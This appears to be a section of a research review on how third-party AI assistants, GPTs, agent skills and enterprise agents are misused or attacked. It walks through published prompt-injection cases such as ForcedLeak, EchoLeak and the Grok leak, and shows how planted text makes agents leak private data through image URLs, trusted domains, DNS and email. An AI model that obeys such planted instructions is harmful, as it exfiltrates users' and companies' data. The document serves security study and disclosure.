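In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a narrower definition of misuse and more human review. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, they searched the official GPT Store for 10,000 common English words, collecting 755,297 GPTs in total. They counted a GPT as misused if its name, description or suggested opening questions showed that it broke OpenAI's rules.

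GPT-4o mini gave each GPT a risk score, and two people reviewed those that scored above a threshold. On a test set of 459 GPTs, the model flagged 83% of the misused GPTs at this threshold, and 74% of the GPTs it flagged were misused. In the full survey, it flagged 3,166 GPTs. The researchers kept only the 2,051 that both reviewers considered misused, or 0.27% of all GPTs surveyed.

Human review was necessary because the model wrongly flagged some GPTs. In a sample of 120 of these, 26 were designed to prevent misuse, for example by detecting scams, and 22 involved games or fiction. The researchers also checked 120 GPTs that the model had not flagged and found no misuse, but this result is compatible with a true rate of misuse of up to about 2.5%, or nearly 19,000 GPTs in a collection this large.

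Most of the 2,051 GPTs do not seem to have attacked their users. The largest categories were illegal activity (710), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). OpenAI's rules on fraud also cover academic dishonesty, and many GPTs in the fraud category rewrote AI-generated text to evade detectors. One developer published 97 GPTs for this purpose in four hours. Economic harm includes gambling, such as sports betting. Any victim of the GPTs in these categories is usually someone other than the user, such as a teacher.

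To test whether the GPTs delivered what they advertised, Shen and colleagues tried the suggested opening questions of 1,314 of them. Most answered, but the answer rate varied by category. Among GPTs that used no tools, the rate was 46% for hate speech and 84% for malware. The researchers stress that GPTs using outside services were more likely to answer questions about illegal activity, but only 53 of the 4,579 conversations involved an outside service. In the economic harm category, GPTs using outside services answered less often than those without tools, partly because connections failed.

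### Links to phishing sites

A developer who wants to defraud users is unlikely to say so in a GPT's description. Shen and colleagues therefore also checked 26,275 web domains from GPT listings with VirusTotal, which combines results from more than 90 security scanners. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it, and found 50, linked to 446 GPTs. Scanners associated 33 of these domains with phishing and 28 with malware, with some overlap.

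One developer published 21 GPTs about subjects such as cryptocurrency and quantum computing. Their descriptions promised free registration and high profits, and arrows pointed to the developer's web link. VirusTotal rated the linked site harmless, but that site redirected visitors to a phishing site.

The GPTs that advertised a fraudulent website are the best evidence in these surveys that someone used custom GPTs against their users. This case is at level 4 because the attempt was real but the researchers did not identify a victim. The fraud did not require an action or prompt injection. Another developer's 80 GPTs displayed a suspected malware site beside the developer's name. They had 139,435 interactions, but this figure counts use of the GPTs, not visits to the site.

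The number of suspicious domains depends heavily on how many scanners have to agree:

| Study | Domains checked | Scanners required | Domains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPTs Window Shopping* | 439 | 1 | 89 (20.3%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 7,623 | 1 | 677 (8.9%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 26,275 | 4 | 50 (0.2%) |

The samples also differ, and *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024) is the smallest of the three studies. Google Safe Browsing, a separate service, flagged none of the domains Hou and colleagues checked and only three of those Shen and colleagues checked, so many of the domains that only one scanner flagged are probably harmless.

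*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found no malicious redirects in 1,000 GPTs. That fits Shen and colleagues' finding that fewer than one in 1,000 GPTs was linked to a malicious domain.

Shen and colleagues also scanned the addresses of outside services that GPTs' actions used, 90 from misused GPTs and 500 from others, and found nothing malicious. This does little to rule out data theft, because a server that a thief sets up just to receive tax numbers may have no bad reputation for a scanner to find.

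### Skills and MCP servers

Intent is easier to establish for skills than for custom GPTs, because researchers can search the scripts in skills for code that steals passwords or installs malware. A custom GPT's request for an email address may be careless, but hidden code that sends passwords to a stranger is unlikely to be an accident.

Automated scanning still produces many doubtful results. According to *Context Matters* (2026), marketplaces' own scanners flag 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. These differences may be due more to the scanners than to the skills. A legitimate skill for publishing a website may need to read a password and send data over the internet, as a malicious one might.

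Researchers who confirm cases individually find far fewer malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour. For *MalSkills* (2026), two researchers reviewed 620 skills that their tool had flagged and rejected more than a third. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) separates skills that hide a harmful purpose from tools openly made for attacks, which security testers may have good reason to use.

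| Scan | Skills collected | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 hidden malicious skills | 0.06% |

These shares are probably too low, since researchers can confirm only cases that their tools flag and that they have time to review. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub, but its researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of 31,132 skills, notes that scans also miss skills that a marketplace has already removed.

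The share of malicious skills can also change quickly. ClawHub at one point had more than 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of the registry, according to a Cisco figure cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026). The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* found that a single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 703 malicious skills from ClawHub came from a few large campaigns, which mostly used familiar kinds of malware.

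Confirmed malicious skills are level 4 evidence, because real attackers published them for others to install. A marketplace scan doesn't show who installed them or what those people lost.

Surveys of MCP servers have focused more on security flaws than on malicious operators. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for flaws. An outside estimate from May put the number of MCP-related addresses at more than 21,000, so the sample may be a small part of the total. The set of servers also changed quickly, so a security check can soon be out of date. Of 464 servers found in one search, 193 were missing from another three days later.

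*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that outsiders could hijack some servers in four registries. Some owners had accidentally included a GitHub access token in their public listing, and anyone who copied a working token could use it to alter the owner's server. This finding doesn't establish that any server was actually hijacked.

### Review and removal

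Store review did not reliably stop harmful assistants. Hou and colleagues published a GPT that looked like a task manager but had a list of phishing sites in its knowledge files. It helped ordinary users with their tasks and revealed entries from the list to anyone who typed a certain phrase. The researchers deleted it after the test. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI stated in its terms at the time that it might not review GPTs at all, so this one may not have been reviewed.

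OpenAI acted faster when researchers gave it a list. Shen and colleagues reported 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone two weeks later. Many had been in the store for months. Five developers replaced a removed GPT with a similar one, and one did so by just dropping the word "jailbreak" from the GPT's name. Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 GPTs, of which 1,643 (64%) had disappeared by the time they submitted their paper. Marketplaces removed all 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*.

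These removals are some evidence that the researchers were right, but they don't show that the developers meant harm. A platform can remove an assistant for breaking a rule without judging the developer's intent, and some developers may have withdrawn theirs voluntarily.

Automated checks have not kept malicious skills out of registries. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks. More warnings may not help much, because users who see a warning on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore it.

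## Flaws researchers proved in live products: data theft

Surveys of assistant stores can show that an assistant asks for a taxpayer number, but they rarely show that anyone receives it. Security researchers get closer to showing this by attacking live products. They plant instructions where a product will read them, give it an ordinary task, and check whether data arrives somewhere they control. If it does, they report the flaw to the vendor. The attacker in these tests is an outsider, a type of attacker that Tao and colleagues left out of their threat model.

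### How planted text becomes a data leak

For the theft to work, the assistant has to read the planted text and follow it. It then has to gather private data, usually data it already has permission to see, and put it where the attacker can read it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the combination that makes this possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

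Getting the data out often takes the most ingenuity. The most common trick is to put the data in a web address, just as search terms usually appear in the address of a results page. If planted text makes an assistant write a link that contains a customer's email address, the attacker's server records that email address as soon as someone opens the link. An image works even better, because many chat windows load images without a click. The image doesn't need to exist, because the request for it delivers the data.

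An assistant can also leak data by sending an email or by writing a record that the attacker can open, such as a shared calendar event.

A test proves data theft only if private data reaches the attacker. The assistant may follow the planted text but have no access to private data, or it may write a link that would send the data out but that the chat window doesn't load.

A defender only has to block one step of the attack, and Willison argues that the easiest one to remove is generally the route by which data leaves. Platforms often try to do this with an allowlist of domains that an assistant may link to or load images from. But in several of the cases below, the attacker could read data sent to a destination that the platform trusted.

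### ForcedLeak: a web form and a five-dollar domain

In September 2025 the security company Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack that made an AI agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform send sales contacts' email addresses to an outside server. Companies use Agentforce to build agents that work with the contacts and sales records they keep in Salesforce. They configure these agents for their own staff or customers, much as a developer configures a custom GPT.

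The planted text came in through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that saves the answers from a public web form as a "lead", or possible customer. Anyone visiting the company's website can fill in the form. The researchers chose the Description field because it held 42,000 characters, while the fields for names, companies and email addresses held 40 or 80 (Noma's full report, reposted by Nytro, 2025, in *ForcedLeak*).

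Noma's text looked like a short list of questions from a customer. In it, Noma asked for the email addresses of the company's leads and for an image whose URL would contain them. An employee then told the agent to check this lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent looked up the email addresses and included the image in its reply. The request for the image sent the email addresses to Noma's server, which logged them.

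Salesforce had an allowlist of domains the browser could load images from, which should have prevented this. But one domain on the list had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and the browser still trusted it. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that an attack through this trusted domain had a good chance of going undetected.

The employee's request is a weak point in the demonstration. Noma wrote it and included an instruction to answer the lead's questions, so the agent could treat most of the planted instructions as part of its task. A request for only the lead's phone number might not have triggered the attack. Requests like Noma's are plausible in a sales office, but Noma's report gives no success rate for this wording or any other.

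Noma seems to have used its own Salesforce account, so no customer lost data. The demonstration is level 3 evidence against Agentforce because the weaknesses were in Salesforce's product. It is weaker evidence about any particular company's agent, which might have had less access to the records.

Salesforce received the report on 28 July 2025 and acknowledged it three days later. On 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for agents' output, according to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*. It also regained control of the expired domain. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* described the flaw as still awaiting a CVE number, and Salesforce doesn't seem to have assigned one since.

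It is unclear whether Salesforce looked for earlier thefts. Its statement to the press covered the patches and its work with researchers. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* has no entry that names ForcedLeak, although in a June 2025 entry about a different flaw, the company said it had found no evidence of exploitation.

Noma advised customers to search their stored leads for unusual instructions. Planted text stays in the database until someone deletes it, so a search would reveal attempts, but not whether they succeeded. The expired domain's ownership history could also help, since an earlier attacker would have had to register the domain to use it. But a clean history wouldn't rule out earlier thefts, because the allowlist also included Amazon's hosting domain, where anyone can rent a server, and attackers may have been able to send data there instead.

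### Two more leaks through the same form

In April 2026 another security company, Capsule, published PipeLeak, an attack that also started with text in a public lead form. The agent sent the data by email, so the new list of trusted web addresses didn't apply. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the agent could send out many lead records at once.

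Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", because customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that having to approve everything would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce later said it had fixed the specific scenario and agents' email actions now required approval by default, according to Claw Times (2026). Customers could already have blocked the attack, but many people never change a default setting, and Salesforce changed this one only after the disclosure.

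SalesBleed followed in September 2026. Researchers at Zenity, another security company, again planted text through the web form, and the agent leaked company names and deal sizes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* reports that they got around Salesforce's trusted-address control by using the domain name system (DNS). Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the website's name in DNS, and the lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner runs. If the name contains stolen data, an attacker who owns the domain receives it even if the page never loads.

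| Flaw | Published | Data leaked in the test | Way out | Salesforce's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Leads' email addresses | Image request to an expired domain | Regained the domain and enforced trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak | April 2026 | Lead records, in bulk | Email | Approval by default for email actions |
| SalesBleed | September 2026 | Company names and deal sizes | DNS lookup | Closed the bypass in August 2026 |

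All three fixes dealt mainly with how data could be sent out. The agents still had to read what strangers wrote in the form, so planted text could still influence them.

### Agents built in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio also lets companies build their own agents. In July 2025 Zenity described an attack on an agent that handled incoming email. The attacker sent it a message with planted instructions, and the agent replied with customer records. The agent processed new messages automatically, so nobody at the company had to do anything. Zenity wrote, in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, that dozens of complete records fitted into one email.

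The agent was a replica that Zenity modelled on a well-known example built by the consulting firm McKinsey, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). This puts the test closer to level 2, and McKinsey's own agent might have behaved differently. Microsoft fixed the problem in April 2025, which suggests that the fault lay at least partly in the platform. The Office 365 IT Pros article is a useful second opinion because it calls this report sobering, even though it says that security researchers' reports are often overhyped.

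Capsule found a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio agents that read forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Text in a comment field made the agent collect customers' names, addresses and phone numbers and send them out by email. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data.

Capsule reported ShareLeak on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. ShareLeak's entry in the public register, CVE-2026-21520, appeared a week later, according to stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Claw Times says the patch did not fully prevent data theft, because data escaped despite the safety system's warning. But CSO Online describes that escape as part of the original finding, so it is unclear whether anyone showed the attack working after the patch.

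Capsule published ShareLeak and PipeLeak when it launched publicly with $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). The other companies that found the flaws described in this section also sell security products or services, but their commercial interest matters less when the vendor has checked and fixed the flaw.

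### Platform-owned comparison: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The other main cases involve assistants that the platform's owner configures and runs. These aren't third-party assistants, but the same attack chain works on them, and the owner can't blame a customer's settings as easily.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an employee's emails and documents by searching them for relevant passages and giving those to the model. A stranger's email can be among those passages. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Copilot leak any data in its context, which could include other emails and confidential files.

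They called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link. Copilot still had to retrieve the email, normally while answering a question from the employee. To get the data out, the researchers had to bypass several defences in turn. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded a classifier Microsoft had trained to detect planted instructions and got around a filter that removed links.

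Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3. Customers did not have to install anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* lists no affected version, presumably because Microsoft updates the service for everyone at once.

Reporting on EchoLeak is also the clearest about whether attackers had already exploited the flaw. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not reached sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service, so it was much better placed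 to know than Aim Labs, but it doesn't seem to have explained how it searched or how far back its records went.

### More leaks from Copilot

Copilot still had data-theft flaws after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In June 2026 the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers take emails, security codes and files after the victim clicked one link. Varonis rated it critical, but Microsoft gave it 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). Two months later Microsoft patched CoSnitch, another Varonis finding, which used a specially written web address to take data from the personal and business versions of Copilot.

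On 3 December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more ways to make Copilot leak data. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as zero-click attacks that begin with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes the different ways out:

- *Images.* Copilot put confidential data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image. The request delivered the data to the attacker's server.
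- *Documents.* Copilot created a file that contained an address with the data in it. Microsoft's own background systems then opened the address. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- *Code.* Copilot ran a Python program in an environment that was supposed to have no access to outside networks. The researchers found a way around the restriction and sent the data directly.

In the first two routes, Microsoft's own systems made the request that delivered the data, so a control that monitored only the employee's browser would have missed it. Each route worked on its own, but the researchers did not demonstrate all three together.

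Microsoft patched the code route in September and the other two in November. All three have CVE numbers, although two of the public records had no details when the report came out. Cato said it was not aware of any affected customers, but this is much weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak because Cato can't see what happens in every customer's Copilot.

The "hackers" in the title of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) were Cato's researchers, who reported the flaws to Microsoft. The article calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", which could easily give the impression that criminals were using it.

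### Platform-owned comparison: the Gemini calendar flaw

In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed that an attacker could make Google's assistant, Gemini, leak private meetings by sending the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The attack needed no link, image or email. According to The Hacker News (2026), the planted text lay dormant in the invitation and let the attacker bypass Google Calendar's privacy controls.

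The text took effect when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar, then created a new event containing details of the victim's private meetings. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* reports that Gemini also added the attacker to this event, which let the attacker read the details. A list of trusted web addresses would not have prevented the theft, because the data travelled through Google's own calendar.

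Google had already fixed the flaw when Miggo published it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). There doesn't appear to be a CVE number, or a public statement about whether Google searched for earlier cases. Such a search might be easier here than for the other leaks, because the attack leaves an unexpected event in the victim's calendar, while an image request usually leaves nothing the victim would notice.

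Besides reading data, Miggo's attack created deceptive calendar events. Attacks that make changes in a user's accounts can cause harm even if no information leaks.

### Platform-owned comparison: the Grok chat-history leak

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok, that still worked when the security company published it on 20 August. When the victim asked Grok to summarise a web page, Grok sent the page's owner the victim's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every message the victim had typed in that conversation.

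The page contained encrypted instructions and what Grok needed to decrypt them. Filters that look for suspicious wording couldn't read the instructions because they don't run decryption programs, but Grok ran one in its Python environment. The decrypted instructions were to build an address that contained the user's data and open it. Adversa argues that Grok trusted this text more than it would have trusted the same words on a web page, because it was the output of Grok's own program.

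In Adversa's recorded demonstration, Grok did not ask for confirmation or display a warning. The attack is "zero-click" only after the victim has asked about the attacker's page, and Adversa did not test how often people would do that. Adversa also sells a product that it says can block this type of attack on coding agents. Still, the published trace shows Grok opening addresses that contained the user's data, a step that many weaker demonstrations omit.

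Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. The flaw does not seem to have received a CVE number, and xAI had not said whether it had looked for earlier thefts. Because xAI had neither fixed the flaw nor publicly confirmed it, the evidence for it comes only from Adversa.

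Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* had already shown such a leak from Grok in December 2024. The version of Grok in X's iPhone app sent earlier chat messages to an outside server through an image. The server received the data, so this attack chain was also complete. Willison, writing under the same title, notes that xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a label companies often use for findings they don't consider security flaws. The image loaded without a click, so Aim Labs' claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI attack depends on how one defines the term.

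### What a vendor's confirmation proves

A vendor's fix is strong evidence that a reported flaw was real, because the vendor can inspect its own system and has little reason to spend engineers' time on a problem that doesn't exist. But a vendor would fix the flaw whether or not criminals had used it. By fixing the flaws reported to them, Salesforce, Microsoft and Google therefore confirmed only that outsiders could have stolen data.

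The absence of a fix is harder to interpret, because the vendor may have been unable to reproduce the attack, considered it unimportant or not finished the work. Adversa could still run its attack on Grok 11 weeks after reporting it, so xAI's silence is poor evidence that the problem wasn't real.

Whether a flaw gets a CVE number depends partly on the vendor's habits. PipeLeak and ShareLeak are similar attacks that the same company published on the same day, but only the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a number. Counting CVE entries would make Copilot Studio look more vulnerable than Agentforce, when Microsoft may just have been more willing to register the problem. Severity scores rate what an attacker could do with a flaw, so EchoLeak's 9.3 isn't evidence that anyone exploited it.

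Some public databases blur the distinction between researchers' demonstrations and real thefts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are marked as AI-generated. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) says that PipeLeak and ShareLeak were "exploited in practice", but the event it describes is Capsule's research. OECD's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026) similarly says that the calendar flaw led to unauthorised access to users' data. Counting such entries as thefts would mean counting researchers' attacks on their own test accounts.

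There is no evidence of a real victim in any of the four main cases, so all of them stay at level 3. How strongly this suggests that there were no victims depends on who looked for them. Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak makes a large undetected theft less likely. The vendors' silence on ForcedLeak, the Gemini flaw and the Grok leak is almost no evidence either way.

A fixed flaw is also weak evidence of today's risk if it was a single mistake, such as a domain that someone forgot to renew. Later findings in the same products are better evidence. Researchers published three leaks through the same Agentforce form within about a year, and four sets of findings about Microsoft's own Copilot in 18 months. These attacks no longer work as published, but researchers will probably find more.

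One reason is that an allowlist checks where data goes but not who can read it there. Willison describes a January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent, which could send data only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service. The security company Prompt Armor made the agent upload the user's files to an account that the company controlled on that service.

Filters for suspicious text also leave the underlying flaw in place, which is that the model confuses data with instructions. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* compares them to a safety rail added to a dangerous bend when engineers should have rebuilt the bend. A filter that stops 99% of attacks is useful against careless attackers, but Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

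Searching for these flaws is also getting easier. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts that led to ReLeak, and criminals can use the same method without reporting what they find.

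## Flaws researchers proved in live products: acting through connected services

The calendar attack on Gemini worked partly because the assistant could write to the victim's calendar as well as read it. An assistant connected to a mailbox, a code repository or a company's sales records can often send, publish or change things there using someone else's access. An attacker who can steer the assistant can use that access without learning a password.

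Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Johann Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his security blog Embrace The Red, describes a confused deputy as a system that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Before chat assistants, the best-known example was the web browser. Without a visitor knowing, a malicious web page can make their browser send a command to their home router, such as one that changes its firewall settings.

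Suppose the tax helper can add deadlines to an accountant's calendar, and a client's PDF contains a hidden instruction to cancel next week's meetings. If the tax helper follows it, the calendar service receives a request with a valid login. The service can check that the tax helper has permission to edit the calendar, but it can't check whether the instruction came from the accountant or the PDF.

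### Planted text that sets off a second plugin

In spring 2023, Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page through a browsing plugin. The page contained instructions to look for flights, and ChatGPT searched for some using Expedia's plugin, although the user hadn't asked it to. The search was harmless, but it showed that content fetched by one plugin could trigger another. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger suggested calling this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery", after the browser attack cross-site request forgery.

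A more serious version followed in May. It combined WebPilot, a plugin that fetched web pages, with Zapier's plugin, which could reach a user's email, Google Drive, Slack and other accounts. The user asked ChatGPT to open a page containing planted instructions to find the user's latest email, summarise it in 20 words, add the summary to a web address and open that address with WebPilot. Opening the address sent the summary to the attacker. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working demonstration of its kind that he had seen.

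Every step of the attack ran on plugins that anyone could install. Rehberger seems to have used his own accounts, so this is level 3 evidence. He describes the flaw as found "in the wild", meaning in a published plugin, and no criminal was involved. Zapier quickly changed its plugin to require the user's confirmation.

OpenAI soon told plugin developers that the store would reject plugins that acted without asking the user. Rehberger doubted that reviewers enforced this. For Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he went through 445 approved plugins and found 51 that used OAuth logins and so probably acted in the user's name. He tested a few of these and found more that planted text could control. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a malicious page could make all of a user's private GitHub repositories public.

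Rehberger also published a milder version that readers could try on their own accounts at their own risk. It created a new repository and posted a question in each private repository. Few demonstrations of this kind let outsiders check the flaw themselves.

Rehberger says he had contacted OpenAI at least four times over several months, with little response. OpenAI acted faster after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created an entry in a GitHub project's issue list without being asked, apparently with no attacker involved. It removed Chat with Code a few hours after the story reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, because the plugin did not ask for confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Other plugins remained vulnerable.

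The same mechanism still worked after the 2023 plugins. In a 2025 demonstration, Zenity used an MCP server to connect the AI coding tool Cursor to Jira, which companies use to track tasks. A malicious Jira ticket contained instructions for the agent to collect passwords and keys and send them to the attacker. Some companies automatically turn incoming emails into tickets, so a stranger could plant these instructions by sending an email. Zenity found hundreds of such setups, SecurityWeek reported. In May 2026, criminals used a closely related attack to take at least $170,000 from the trading bot Bankr by getting it to obey another assistant's output, according to The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026).

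### Logins that let in the wrong person

An attacker can also take over a connection without fooling the model. When a user links an account through OAuth, the service that holds the account issues a code, and whoever presents that code gets access. This is safe only if the code is issued to the right person, sent to the right place, and connected to the right account. Salt Security (2024) reported three flaws in 2023 plugins and in ChatGPT, each of which broke one of these conditions.

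The most serious flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit that many developers used to build plugins. A request for a code included a member ID, and PluginLab did not check that the request came from that member. The ID was easy to find because PluginLab calculated it from the user's email address with a standard formula. An attacker who knew the email address of someone using AskTheCode, a plugin for questions about GitHub projects, could get a code for that person's account and give it to ChatGPT. The attacker could then use ChatGPT to list the victim's private repositories and read the files in them, without the victim clicking on anything.

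The second flaw was that several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI, did not check where the login procedure would send the code. An attacker could send a user a login link containing the attacker's own address, and if the user clicked it, the code would go to the attacker.

The third flaw was in ChatGPT. Unlike the other two, which gave the attacker access to the victim's account, it connected the victim's ChatGPT to the attacker's plugin. The attacker created a plugin, began to install it, and sent the victim the link that completed the installation. If the victim was logged in to ChatGPT, clicking the link installed the plugin in their account without asking them, as SC Media explains. The plugin might then receive what they typed.

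Salt Security's researchers demonstrated the takeover through AskTheCode, a live product that other people had built, so it counts as level 3 evidence. The company did not say in its announcement whose accounts the researchers used. The researchers had reported the ChatGPT flaw in July 2023 and the plugin flaws in September, and OpenAI and the developers fixed all of them. Salt Security also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, but it did not say who had looked for such evidence.

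Salt published the flaws on 13 March 2024, six days before OpenAI blocked new conversations with the old plugins, so readers had little left to protect. The flaws were ordinary web security mistakes, and a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection would not have prevented them. They are still relevant because any assistant that links to users' accounts needs a correctly built login procedure.

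### An action aimed at OpenAI's own network

In 2025 Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, noticed a weakness in the actions of custom GPTs while building one. The developer of an action supplies a web address, and OpenAI's servers send the request to it. Those servers can reach internal addresses that outsiders can't, so OpenAI has to check that the developer hasn't supplied one. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI did not check properly. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery. The server is the confused deputy because it uses its position inside the network for an outsider's benefit.

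Krut directed the action to an internal service of Azure, the Microsoft cloud on which this part of ChatGPT ran. Programs on Azure use that service to get information about their own setup and access tokens that identify them to other parts of the cloud. The service returned a token belonging to ChatGPT.

The request forgery therefore worked in full against OpenAI's live system, using a GPT that Krut had built. This is level 3 evidence because the flaw was in the platform. According to SecurityWeek, the token could have given access to the cloud infrastructure behind ChatGPT, but Krut does not seem to have tried this. The damage would have depended on what OpenAI allowed the token to do. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it.

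SecurityWeek could not tell whether OpenAI had paid Krut. OpenAI offered up to $100,000 for critical flaws, but its average payment over the previous three months was under $800. A working token for OpenAI's cloud account might have been worth more to a criminal.

LibreChat, an open alternative to ChatGPT whose users can also build agents with actions, made the same mistake. By default, the affected version let actions contact any service, including internal ones, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026). Any platform that sends requests to addresses chosen by outside developers has to solve this problem.

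### Company agents in Copilot Studio

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on an email-handling agent in which a stranger's message made the agent reply with customer records. The attack depended on knowing the names of the agent's knowledge files and tools, which the researchers first learned by emailing it. They then used those names in their instructions. One message made the agent send back an entire file of account managers, and another made it fetch the customer records from Salesforce.

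The whole chain worked on Zenity's simplified copy of McKinsey's agent, so the test never put McKinsey's own customers at risk. The file held only about ten rows, but Zenity estimated that an agent could leak about 100 at a time. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March 2025, three weeks after Zenity reported it, and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000.

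Zenity's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that recognised the malicious messages. The original wording stopped working, but Zenity warns that prompt injection is still possible with other wording. The damage was possible because whoever configured the agent let it accept email from anyone and look up every customer. SecurityWeek reported that Zenity found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that interacted with the internet. Strangers might be able to contact these agents, but Zenity did not break into them.

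The developer can also be the victim. Tenable (2025) showed that a customer could get a free trip from a travel-booking agent built in Copilot Studio by typing a request that made it change the price from $1,000 to $0. This was direct prompt injection, and the agent appears to have been built for the test. The agent needed permission to edit bookings, and Tenable's researchers used that permission to change a field the developer had not meant customers to control.

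*CoPhish* (Datadog Security Labs, October 2025) describes an attack in which the developer of a Copilot Studio agent is malicious. These agents can have a "Login" button, and the developer decides where it leads. In the attack, it leads to a genuine Microsoft page that asks the user to let the attacker's app read and send their email, among other things. If the user accepts, the agent receives an access token, forwards it to the attacker's server, and continues the chat as normal.

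The agent's web address is on a real Microsoft domain, and the page resembles Microsoft's own Copilot. The user's network traffic also doesn't show the theft, because Microsoft's servers send the token. Datadog ran the full attack on a test user and received a token with permission to read, change and send email and to edit notes. The researchers built the agent and played the victim, so this is level 2 evidence. They did not report sending email with the token, but that would have been a routine use of its permissions.

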